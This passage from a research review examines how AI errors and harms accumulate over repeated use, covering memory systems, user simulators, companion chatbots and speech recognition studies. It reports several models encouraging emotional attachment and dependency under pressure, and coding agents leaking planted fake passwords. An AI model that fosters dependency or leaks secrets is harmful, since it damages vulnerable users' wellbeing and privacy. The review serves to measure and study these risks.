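The researchers measured these rates on two sets of probes. The base set is a random sample of harmless requests, so it can estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. For the hard set, the researchers chose harmless requests that had already led at least one memory design to a violation in a pilot run, so its rates don't apply to harmless requests in general. If 2% of a patient's emails were requests of this kind and the rest never caused trouble, a rate of 0.4 on the hard set would mean that 0.8% of all the emails got an unsafe reply.

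The hard set is useful for comparing memory designs because a small random sample might contain too few violations to tell them apart. However, the way its requests were selected could exaggerate the upward trend. If the pilot used full memories, for example, the selection would have favoured requests that go wrong only when the memory is full. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that the base set shows the same trend at lower rates.

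The rates are also upper bounds. A language model judged whether replies were safe, and a person who checked 855 pairs of replies confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. The researchers argue that false alarms can't create a trend because they raise the rate equally at every exposure. But the judge raised 112 false alarms about replies with memory and only 35 about replies without it, so false alarms might also become more likely as memory grows.

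In a second experiment, the researchers tested for leaks without using the judge. They gave coding agents files containing unique fake passwords and searched the agents' output for them. Before each of 20 tasks, they added up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, routine work to the agent's memory. Leaks became more common with more memory in all seven combinations of model and software tested. However, the counts were small. GPT-5.4's highest leak rates on two platforms were 0.10 and 0.30, or two and six of the 20 tasks.

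### When a system rewrites its own memory

The best evidence that a system's own small errors can compound comes from systems that turn experience into general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 33 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory, with an average accuracy of 58.5% per attempt. The system then wrote lessons from the puzzles' correct solutions and revised them as it received more solutions. Its accuracy was 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten.

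The solutions were correct, so the errors must have come from rewriting the lessons. On 19 puzzles that the model had always solved, accuracy stayed at 100% when the system wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once. When it revised them after every puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Zhang and colleagues explain that each revision loses some detail and can add a false rule, which influences the next revision. This is compounding in the full sense, but the result is a loss of puzzle-solving skill. Notes about a person's needs might deteriorate in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

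Deleting a false rule from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a false rule influences what an agent does, the agent records its actions, and it later derives the same rule from that record. For example, a tutoring system that has noted that a student is weak at analysis might set easier work. The student's record would then contain only easy work, and the system would conclude again that the student is weak at analysis.

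Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept their lessons with agents that kept only the records and wrote new guidance for each task. With Llama-4-Scout, agents that kept lessons succeeded on 26.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 54.7% for agents that kept only the records. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. Keeping lessons clearly hurt performance, but the comparison doesn't prove that the loop was the reason, because a false lesson also does damage each time the agent reads it.

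### Editing a model's past replies

Even a model without stored notes receives its own earlier replies as input during a conversation. Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much those replies affect the final answer. They took recorded conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

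Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller comparison, padding the replacement to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so shorter text doesn't explain the gain.

This small average gain combines larger gains and losses. Among tasks that the model had either passed or failed, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most on tasks where the model had to call software functions, and it made performance on coding tasks worse. Replacing all the earlier replies removes useful work as well as mistakes. The 0.027 gain is therefore the net effect of removing both, and the effect of past errors alone could be larger.

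The researchers then edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been luck, because the researchers tried about six edits per conversation, and where the model had simply failed, its score couldn't get any lower.

To check whether the effect was due to chance, the researchers reran 40 conversations with one model, with and without the edits. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, so some of the effect is real. Most single edits in the main experiment changed nothing, which suggests that a few replies can have a large influence while the rest have little.

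The design's main limit is that the user's messages stay fixed. Suppose the model wrongly assumed that a user wanted a train ticket, and the user's next message was "No, I meant a bus." If the researchers remove the wrong assumption, the user's correction stays in the conversation. A real person would have written something else and might have finished the task sooner.

Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out how users would adapt to different replies. This matters for cumulative harm because a person who has seen several errors may simplify their requests, stop correcting the system or give up. When Xiao and colleagues corrected only the conversation and left the false memory in place, they still removed 28% of the remaining effect, which suggests that part of an error persists through the user's side of the exchange. Their user was a language model that wrote new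 questions in response to each reply. Such simulated users make it possible to test much longer histories.

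## Simulated users in long and repeated conversations

Unlike the fixed user messages in the experiment by Li, Fu and colleagues, a user simulator (a language model told to play a user) can react to each reply. Most tests that use one follow the same steps:

1. Researchers write a persona, which describes the user's age, circumstances and way of writing.
2. They write a scenario, which sets out what the user wants and how the conversation should develop.
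3. The user simulator plays the persona and writes the user's messages.
4. The target model, the one under test, replies without access to the persona or scenario.
5. Another language model, the judge, scores the replies against written criteria.
6. The researchers combine the judge's scores into one or more scores for the whole trajectory.

Some researchers use fixed scripts instead of a simulator. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) fed models real messages about mental health one sentence at a time, over 20 turns. Every model then receives the same words, but the user carries on as if the model had not replied.

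The last step matters most for cumulative harm. Suppose a judge scores six replies in each of two conversations, from 0 (fine) to 3 (bad). The first conversation scores 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and the second scores 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0. Both average 1.5, but the first worsens by about 0.7 points per turn while the second improves at the same rate. The first reaches a score of 2 or higher at turn 4, and the second does so at turn 1. A useful trajectory score therefore records onset (when the bad behaviour starts), persistence (how long it lasts) and recurrence (whether it comes back after stopping).

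Onset is sensitive to the judge's mistakes because the chance of at least one wrong flag grows with every turn, as with the medical chat filter's false alarms. The judge would flag more bad behaviour in a longer test even if the model never got worse, so researchers need a control conversation of the same length.

### One conversation or many sessions

A hundred turns in one afternoon and ten turns a day for ten days give the same amount of exposure but test different things. In a new session, the model no longer has the earlier conversation, except for anything its memory system saved. Researchers can use fixed probes to test what carried over. Between sessions, people also forget things, talk to friends, or decide not to come back.

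Chia and colleagues point out that real harmful interactions may take months to build up. Simulating months of use also requires simulating what happens to the user between conversations, which most user simulators don't do.

### Escalating attachment in CoMPASS

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models encourage parasocial attachment, an emotional bond with something that can't return it. One overly affectionate reply probably does little damage, but hundreds might help a lonely person replace friends with a chatbot. Such replies could add up in a similar way to misrecognition and undervaluing, though they are neither.

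Claude Sonnet 4 played four people: a 22-year-old student, a 34-year-old office manager who writes fiction, a 41-year-old lawyer and a 58-year-old widower. Each began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework. The conversation then followed one of five conditions. In three of them, the user gradually escalated one kind of behaviour:

- *Anthropomorphism*, treating the model as if it had a mind or a body.
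- *Attachment*, expressing affection and looking for it in return.
- *Dependency*, handing over decisions and using the model in place of other people.

A fourth condition combined all three. In the fifth, the control, the same person talked to the model without escalating anything. The control shows how warm a model normally is, so researchers don't mistake that warmth for a response to pressure.

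Running five trials of each combination with eight target models produced 800 transcripts of up to 12 turns. The simulator could end a conversation early if the model repeatedly refused the escalation or accepted all of it. A judge scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). The table gives the average score over all five conditions, followed by two trajectory scores for attachment when the user escalated everything at once.

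| Model | Average score | Change in attachment score per turn | Median turn at which attachment score first reached 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 | never |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 | never |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | +0.04 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 | 5 |
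| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.23 | 4 |

Combined pressure raised the overall score significantly above the control for six models, by between 0.24 points (GPT-5) and 0.85 (Gemini 3 Flash). The two Claude models' scores rose by less than 0.05, which could be chance. One trajectory score isn't enough, because a model may slip and then recover. GPT-5's attachment score, for example, didn't rise over the conversation on average but could still reach 2.

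Models from the same company scored more alike than models of similar size. Singh and colleagues conclude that post-training probably matters more than size, though companies also differ in their training data and in many other ways. The models tested were the ones consumers could use for free in April 2026, so the scores may not apply to the companies' current products.

The change per turn depends partly on the simulator's instructions, which fitted the whole escalation into 12 turns. It would be much smaller with a person who took a year to become equally attached, even if the model's final behavior were the same. Singh and colleagues expect longer conversations to be worse. In one 36-turn trial, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved", but one trial can't establish a trend.

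The simulator could also open a turn as though days or weeks had passed. This changed only what the user wrote, since the target model still had the whole conversation in its context. CoMPASS therefore tests one long conversation in which the user sometimes mentions that time has passed.

The researchers also told the simulator that the user must never change their mind, even if the model offered an accurate insight. The user's growing attachment is therefore an assumption of the experiment, much as bias against women was an assumption of the promotion models. CoMPASS can show how a model responds when someone becomes more attached to it, but not that the model's replies make anyone lonelier, because a simulated user cannot lose friends or be harmed.

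### When two judges disagree

Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the users and was also the main judge. As a check, GPT-5.2 scored every reply separately. Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. Among conversations with the same target model, the correlation averaged only 0.47.

The higher figure is largely due to differences between models. Two judges can easily agree that a declaration of devotion from Grok is worse than a polite refusal from Claude, but still disagree about which of two Claude conversations is worse. The lower figure applies to the effect of pressure, because each of those comparisons involves a single target model.

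The judges also used the scale differently. Claude gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9% and scored most replies 1 (neutral). If an ordinary reply gets 0 from Claude and 1 from GPT-5.2, and a slightly warmer reply under pressure gets 1 from both, the measured effect is one point with Claude as the judge and zero with GPT-5.2.

This happened often enough to change the results. Singh and colleagues made 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control. In 10 of them, one judge's scores showed a significant effect and the other's did not, and in seven, the two judges' scores showed effects in opposite directions. The highest-scoring model scored 7.1 times as high as the lowest by Claude's scores, but 2.4 times as high by GPT-5.2's.

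The judges agreed much more closely on the ranking of the models. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98, which with eight models means that only one pair of neighbours swapped places. A Claude judge might have favoured Claude models, so it is reassuring that a judge from OpenAI produced nearly the same order. But no person scored the replies, so both judges could share a mistaken idea of what encourages attachment.

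### One verdict per conversation in ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of behaviour in shorter conversations. It draws 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, on subjects including learning, privacy and discrimination. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running these with ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

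Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. It had some freedom, but the scenario set moves for particular turns, such as challenging the model's last answer. These planned moves made repeated conversations more alike. Two runs of the same scenario differed in whether they covered a given objective about 18.9% of the time without the planned moves and 6.1% of the time with them.

GPT-5.6 Luna then judged from each whole conversation whether the behaviour had occurred. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed most in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

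Reading the whole conversation can reveal a failure that isn't visible in the final reply. In one case, a user was deciding whether to move for a job. GPT-5.6 Terra began by helping the user weigh the options, told them to "Turn down this offer" when pressed, and went back to discussing trade-offs when challenged. But a single pass-or-fail verdict on the conversation doesn't record how long a failure lasted, so a model that gave one such instruction would get the same result as a model that gave one at every turn.

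Experts who reviewed a sample thought 71% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, so the 53.1% also doesn't mean that ordinary users meet undesirable behaviour in nearly half their conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call the scenarios stress tests and say they can't represent slower processes such as dependency or the loss of a skill.

Their checks on the judge gave mixed results. It assessed 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. It matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, but pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. On one set of criteria, about AI intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every one of 420 conversations. The researchers want to audit that result before blaming the models, which seems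 right, since a badly worded criterion would produce the same pattern.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that models whose first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time did much worse under sustained adversarial pressure. An adversarial user keeps trying to get a bad reply, but in ordinary repeated use, someone whose name an assistant keeps getting wrong wants the error to stop and may give up long before the hundredth turn.

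### Real people on a simulated platform

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a "simulated" companion platform with real users. The 102 participants, adults in Australia who had already used AI companions, chatted for about ten minutes a day for seven days with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.ai, a role-play service. Because the participants were real people, Deng and colleagues could also ask how they felt during the week and afterwards, which is not possible with simulated users.

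Software searched the 17,305 exchanges for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and two researchers checked what it flagged. Within each day's conversation, the first flag came on average between 13% and 46% of the way through, depending on the group and day, and the last between 51% and 93%. A test of only the opening replies would have missed much of this content.

Flagged content recurred throughout the week but became less common. Harassment fell from about 8.0% of exchanges on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and violence from 11.6% to 8.8%. This decline is the opposite of the escalation that CoMPASS builds into its simulated users. It isn't strong evidence against escalation in general, since a week is short and these participants were paid to come back.

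Deng and colleagues also divided the participants by their levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. About 24% of exchanges were flagged in the healthiest group, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. The researchers put more weight on the timing of the flags, from which they conclude that risk is less predictable for vulnerable people. In the healthiest group, the stretch between the first and last flag stayed at around 40% to 50% of the conversation each day, while in the group with high social anxiety it varied from 5% to over 60%.

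Group sizes and flag counts offer a simpler explanation for at least part of this. The healthiest group had 57 people and the anxious group had 12, so the anxious group's daily averages would vary more by chance. The anxious group also had fewer flags, about 1.7 per person per day compared with 5.6. If flags fell at random points in a conversation, two would span a third of it on average and six would span 71%. The distance between the first and last flag therefore depends partly on the number of flags. Measuring persistence properly would also require counting the flagged turns between the first and last.

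A flagged exchange isn't necessarily harmful. In one, the participant was enjoying a fight scene with a cartoon villain. The daily results are group averages, so they can't show whether the same people encountered flagged content day after day.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Tests of simulators can be unreliable. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, started from real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on apps, games, designs and similar projects. They had a simulator replay the user's part with a new agent, then deliberately spoiled the simulator in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal or telling the simulated user to approve broken work. A good test should give the spoiled simulators lower scores.

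Of four existing sets of tests, two each detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed a simulated user who favoured a particular agent. Some of their combined scores went up when the user approved broken work. A new set of tests by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten faults, though the same team designed the tests and the faults.

Even the new tests missed some flaws. When the researchers cut simulated conversations short, the overall statistics looked more realistic, because the unaltered simulator talked for longer than real users did. A simulator can therefore match the average length of real conversations and still leave at the wrong moment. This matters for cumulative harm, because a long test should measure, among other things, when people give up.

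Simulators that nobody had spoiled also made revealing mistakes:

- *Too much help.* A real user complained that a program was "just like not updating". The simulated user named the faulty code and explained how to fix it. With one simulator, messages containing code were about 3.5 times as common as with real users.
- *Too little criticism.* A user had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files and another only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".
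- *Drift.* A real user chose to make videos about alternate history. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead and kept to that topic. Two existing measures gave this replay full marks.

All three could make repeated errors look less serious than they are. A user who approves everything never sends the correction that starts a frustrating exchange. A user who diagnoses faults helps the agent fix its mistakes. And if the user's goal changes, the judge may not notice that the agent failed to meet the original one.

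Zhou and colleagues also compared how simulated and real users ranked nine agents, which makes 36 pairs. The best simulator on this measure put 30 pairs in the same order as the real users, and the simulator with the best overall score matched them on 26. Simulators this accurate are useful for choosing between agents that differ a lot, but they could easily misorder agents that are close. These were also work tasks, so a simulator that did well on them might still be a poor stand-in for a lonely or distressed person.

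#### Personas and stereotypes

A simulated user's profile can present a passing reaction as a permanent trait. In one of the faults that Zhou and colleagues tested, the profile described dissatisfaction with the original agent as part of the user's character. The simulated user then kept criticising a new agent that had met every requirement. An evaluator could easily mistake this criticism for a lasting effect of earlier errors.

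A similar problem arises when a persona consists mainly of an age, a gender and a job. The simulator has to fill in the rest and may draw on stereotypes. If it makes every widower lonely, the test shows how a model treats a stereotype of widowers. In CoMPASS, the choice of persona accounted for little of the variation in scores. This could mean the target models treat different people alike, or that Claude Sonnet 4 played all four personas in much the same way.

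ImpactBench compares teenagers with adults, but it also adapts the user's circumstances and planned moves to each age, so a difference in scores may come from those changes as much as from age. Simulated users who type can write in a dialect, but they can't reproduce the errors a speech recogniser makes when someone speaks it.

### Sixty simulated days

Simulations of a person's life over many weeks can also become repetitive. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 days in the lives of ten connected characters, with six periods a day, giving 3,600 actions. The simplest method was to give a language model the story so far and ask it to write the next day. With this method, the characters soon began repeating themselves, and a judge model classed 73.5% of their actions as near-duplicates of others.

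E2Sim instead keeps a record of each character's goals, plans and knowledge, along with a record of their shared world, and updates both after every action. A character learns about an event only when news of it reaches them. This cut near-duplicates to 22.3%.

The researchers also found that the models tended to choose successful actions even when prompted to consider setbacks, so long projects finished unrealistically fast. E2Sim therefore writes several possible versions of each action, from good to bad, and picks one at random. When the researchers removed the random choice for 14 days, the share of actions that did not go as intended fell from 49% to 19%.

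This bias would be a serious problem in a test for cumulative harm, because a simulated person whose plans keep working out would seldom show damage from repeated errors. However, the 49% isn't necessarily more realistic than the 19%. It comes from the mix of outcomes that the model writes, each given an equal chance, and not from data on how often real plans fail.

Drift is hard to measure over such a long period because real people do change. Gong and colleagues scored whether changes in a character followed from the character's earlier experiences. E2Sim produced a more varied story than the simplest method but scored lower, with 52.1 out of 100 against 56.5. Preventing E2Sim from creating new long-term goals raised its score from 53.6 to 58.5, but the characters began to run out of projects. A character who hardly changes is easy to keep consistent, so choosing simulators by consistency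 alone could favour simulated users who cannot show a cumulative effect.

Each method ran only once, in one scenario. The scores measure whether the story is coherent, and Gong and colleagues warn against treating it as an accurate picture of real people or ignoring the risk of stereotyping. The study also didn't test an assistant. A researcher could add one with a fixed error rate and see how the characters' requests changed over the 60 days. But the language model would generate a character's reaction to the fiftieth misheard name, and checking whether that reaction was realistic would require people who had been misheard that often.

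## Experiments, surveys and diaries on speech recognition errors

It is easy to find people whose speech has been misrecognised hundreds of times. Speech recognisers make more errors with some dialects and speech disorders than with mainstream speech, and affected people who talk to a phone or smart speaker every day may have experienced these errors for years. Researchers have studied these users with audits, experiments, diaries and surveys, so misrecognition is a good case for comparing what different study designs can show.

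### Word errors and failed requests

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is the word error rate, the number of mistakes per word spoken. If someone says "Call Anya at seven tonight" and the system writes "Call Anna at seven", it has got one of the five words wrong and dropped another, so the rate is 40%. The two errors count the same, although losing "tonight" probably does no damage and the wrong name could send the call to the wrong person.

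Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, measured word error rates for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Many of them also find typing hard, so they have less to fall back on when speech recognition fails. The researchers ran recorded interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it through six commercial services. Every service did worse with the aphasia group, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The best, Rev AI, had an error rate of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the others. The worst, Microsoft's, had rates of 17% and 9%. At Microsoft's rates, a person with aphasia who dictated 500 words a day would have about 40 more errors to find and correct than a person without it.

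The researchers collected these transcripts in October 2023, and at least one company, Google, has since replaced the model they tested, so the gaps may be different now. Their main argument is that a standard audit, which compares two broad groups on one score, can hide much of the harm. That argument is about method and doesn't depend on when the transcripts were collected.

Auditors clean transcripts before they count errors, for example by deleting every "um", and the amount of cleaning can change which service scores better. On aphasic speech, OpenAI's Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service after light cleaning but significantly worse after heavy cleaning. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which version of a halting sentence they preferred. All six chose the shortest, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which left out the fillers, word fragments and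 repetitions. An auditor who rewarded services for printing every false start would favor text that these users didn't want.

Broad groups hide more. The table gives the average word error rate over the six services for each type of aphasia in the recordings.

| Group | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic (mild, fluent) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | 32 | 15.9% |
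| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global (most severe) | 12 | 30.5% |

People with anomic aphasia were closer to the control group than to people with global aphasia. The best choice of product also changed with severity, and Whisper fell from third of six for anomic aphasia to last for global aphasia. An average for "people with aphasia" would therefore mislead both groups. The figure for global aphasia comes from only 12 people, but the ordering matches what clinicians would expect.

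The word error rate also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Whisper sometimes *hallucinated*, inserting whole phrases nobody had said. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 cases by hand, 53 of them in the speech of people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of the aphasia group's recorded passages and 0.2% of the control group's. At the first rate, someone who dictated five such passages a day would get about 22 a year with invented phrases; at the second, three. Long pauses, common in aphasia, made hallucinations more likely, but aphasia still multiplied the odds by about 4.5 when the researchers held pauses, noise and demographic differences constant. They found no hallucinations in the other five services.

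Higher error rates do not necessarily mean that people are distressed or unhappy with a product. Seven people with aphasia answered a survey question about how well speech recognition worked for them. Five said "moderately well", one said "very well" and one said "not well at all". The group was tiny and was recruited through a university programme.

Mahmood and colleagues recorded 2,552 turns with a smart speaker in older adults' homes, and 632 of them, about one in four, went wrong. Only 154 of those failures were speech recognition errors, so a word error rate of zero would not have prevented most of them. In 406 cases the speaker captured the words correctly but then did the wrong thing or nothing. For example, 69 of the 88 failed turns involving reminders were attempts to stop a ringing reminder, often with a phrase like "Thank you" or "I got it", which the device didn't treat as a command.

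The share of turns with errors stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, and only a quarter of errors were corrected at the next attempt. One participant asked about Joe Biden's family, heard about a family of viruses, and congratulated the device on "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you". It hardly matters to the speaker whether the recogniser or a later component was at fault, so an evaluator of cumulative harm should count failed requests as well as wrong words.

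### An experiment with four extra errors

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel et al. (2023) tested how errors affect the person, which these counts do not measure. They describe the study as the first controlled experiment on the psychological effects of speech recognition errors. They took their idea from research on racial microaggressions, which are brief everyday slights, intended or not, that convey something negative about a person's race. A common example is being asked to repeat oneself, which can remind people of a stereotype about how their group speaks. Worry about being judged by that stereotype is called stereotype threat.

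The researchers recruited 108 regular users of voice technology, 54 Black and 54 white, through Craigslist pages in five US cities. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant joined a video call and was told that they were testing a new voice assistant.
2. Slides prompted them to make ordinary requests, such as checking the weather or setting a timer for a pancake.
3. A researcher, hidden from the participant, played prepared replies in a synthetic voice.
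4. The replies contained either many errors or few, depending on a random draw.
5. The participant then filled in questionnaires about their emotions, self-consciousness and self-esteem, their feelings about their social group, and the assistant.

In the high-error version, 35.7% of replies were wrong, compared with 7.1% in the low-error version. Each version had three warm-up requests and eleven main ones, so these rates amount to five wrong replies and one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of four extra errors. For instance, the assistant said it hadn't understood a request for the weather, played Adele's "Hello" when the participant had asked for Lionel Richie's, and set the pancake timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

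Black participants who got the high-error version were more self-conscious than those who got the low-error version. They also felt less positive emotion, had lower self-esteem, thought less highly of their social group, and rated the assistant lower. White participants hardly differed between the two versions on most measures. Their individual self-esteem seemed to suffer, but significantly less than that of Black participants. The researchers had also predicted that errors would make Black participants more anxious, but they don't mention this effect in their summary of the results.

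Black participants rated the assistant 5.30 on average in the low-error version and 4.46 in the high-error version. This is a large effect (a Cohen's d of nearly 1), but with about 27 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5. White participants rated the assistant 4.77 on average with few errors and 5.06 with many. This increase was not statistically significant, and errors are unlikely to have made them like the assistant more. But the increase adds to the contrast between how Black and white participants responded to errors, so the true contrast is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one.

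#### Interpreting the difference

Because every participant in a condition heard the same errors, the experiment separates the number of errors from the damage each one does. Most audits measure only the number. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five leading speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. If each error also did twice as much damage to Black speakers, their total damage would be 3.7 times that of white speakers, but comparing error rates would show a ratio of only 1.8.

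Wenzel et al. based the high-error version on that 35% figure, but a word error rate is not the same as the share of replies that fail. A voice assistant can mishear a third of the words and still play the right song, or mishear one word and ring the wrong person. A better comparison is the home recordings of Mahmood and colleagues, in which about 25% of turns failed for any reason. By that standard, the high-error version was harsh but not implausible. It was still artificial, because the researchers asked participants not to repeat failed requests. People at home can try again, which might restore some sense of control or make things worse.

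The experiment varied the number of errors within one short session and measured people immediately afterwards. It can't show whether the lower self-esteem lasted until the evening or whether a year of errors would lower it further. But the strength of the reaction may itself be a result of accumulation. Four errors in a stranger's test are trivial in isolation, and they may have hurt because participants had already had the same experience many times, with both people and machines.

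That explanation fits the results, but so does a simpler one in which knowing the stereotype is enough and personal history adds nothing. Researchers could test between the two explanations by recording how often speech recognition had misheard each participant before the session. If accumulation is responsible, people with long histories of errors should react more strongly than others of the same race. Wenzel et al. said they had begun a field study with diaries, usage logs and repeated questionnaires, partly because their experiment covered only short-term effects.

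### Errors that other people see

Automatic subtitles show speech recognition errors to an audience, which may judge the speaker by them. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 US adults one-minute excerpts from talks by four South Asian entrepreneurs. They used software to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent while keeping his face, gestures and words the same. Each viewer watched two talks, one with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles containing errors that Google Meet had made. Google Meet's average word error rate on these recordings was 31%, the highest of the seven services the team had tried.

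Viewers then rated how clear and knowledgeable the speaker seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Accent | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |

When speech recognition produced bad subtitles, viewers rated the speaker about half a point lower. They found him less knowledgeable, although they could hear him clearly, and also gave the content of his talk lower ratings. The speaker might never learn that the subtitles had affected how people judged him.

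The researchers had expected viewers to be harder on the Indian accent, but viewers penalised errors equally for both accents. They suggest that the artificial American accent may not have sounded fully American, and a pre-test did find only a small difference between the accents. If the result holds, speakers with poorly recognised accents would still be at a disadvantage because they get more errors. In contrast, Wenzel et al. studied speakers' own reactions and found that the same errors harmed some speakers more than others.

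The penalty in everyday meetings is likely to be much smaller than half a point, because the experiment compared perfect subtitles with very poor ones, while the gaps in error rate between groups in an audit are often closer to eight percentage points. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error rate, a gap of eight points would lower a speaker's score by a little over 0.1 on the five-point scale. That is negligible in one meeting, but it is the kind of small, consistent bias that adds up in the promotion simulations if the same colleagues see someone's garbled words every week and later review their work.

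That last step is a guess, because colleagues who know a person may learn to blame the software, and the experiment didn't ask viewers whom they blamed. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues, which Kadoma and colleagues built on, found that subtitle errors didn't affect how people saw the speaker. Kadoma and colleagues attribute the difference to their tighter control over appearance and delivery. This is reasonable, but an effect that appears only under such tight control may be hard to notice in a real meeting.

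### Two weeks of diaries

In diary studies, people record errors in their own lives soon after they happen. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, followed 30 African American users of voice technology for two weeks. Over five days, each participant reported at least three occasions when they had used it. Participants then described a bad experience, acted it out on video and carried out a set task, such as dictating an email to a colleague.

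Frustration was the most common reaction to errors, reported by 23 participants, while 15 reported anger and 10 anxiety. All but two said they had changed the way they speak to get better results. Having to do this bothered 20 participants, frustrated 16 and made five feel self-conscious. One participant objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am" for a piece of technology.

The researchers chose the 30 participants from 1,865 people who had answered a screening survey, taking only those who had met errors and believed that the way they spoke was the cause. The numbers therefore don't estimate how common such experiences are among African Americans, and it is unsurprising that nearly all the participants had changed their speech. The answers about race are more informative, because the selection should have increased the share of participants who linked errors to race. Only six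 said that their race came to mind when an error occurred, and another six mentioned where they were from. Fifteen agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, and nine disagreed.

Most participants didn't blame themselves either. The most common explanations were that designers hadn't prepared the technology for accents and slang (nine people) and that it didn't understand their speech patterns (six). Five attributed the error to how they had spoken. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that African Americans attribute errors to their race "rather than the system". This is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because most participants described a system that other people had built for somebody else.

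The diary study lasted two weeks but measured feelings about particular errors and did not track general mood or self-esteem from day to day. It shows that misrecognition is a recurring irritation for these users and that some of them connect it with who they are. It did not measure whether the tenth error felt worse than the first. The study also had no white participants, and the researchers accept that a problem such as calling the wrong contact might be just as common for other users.

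### The work of adapting

The most consistent evidence is that people change how they speak. Liang and Wassink's survey of four parts of the US covered this in more detail. The Atlanta questionnaire had a single option for changing how one speaks, but the 129 respondents on the Gulf Coast and in Miami Beach and Tucson could choose from a list of changes. Of these respondents, 72.9% said they speak louder when a system fails, 71.3% slow down, 66.7% enunciate more and 59.7% change their words. Across all four places, 26.5% said they imitate the assistant's way of talking and 21.9% ask somebody else to operate the device.

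Some of these speakers are simply trying to be clear, while others change dialect. One Gulf Coast respondent speaks to Apple's assistant in what they called "my white voice". Linguists call switching between varieties of a language *code-switching*. Another respondent compared the exaggerated pronunciation to "talking to a foreigner". A third, in Tucson, said they think far more about how they talk than in daily life.

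Adaptation makes the burden of errors harder to measure because it lowers the error rate while adding effort that an error log doesn't record. If a person makes ten requests a day, 20% of them fail in natural speech, and each correction takes ten seconds, they lose 20 seconds a day. Speaking carefully might lower the failure rate to 8% and the correction time to 8 seconds, but if it added one second to every request, the total would be 18 seconds. The log would show 60% fewer errors, while the time lost would fall by only 10% and the person would have to monitor every sentence.

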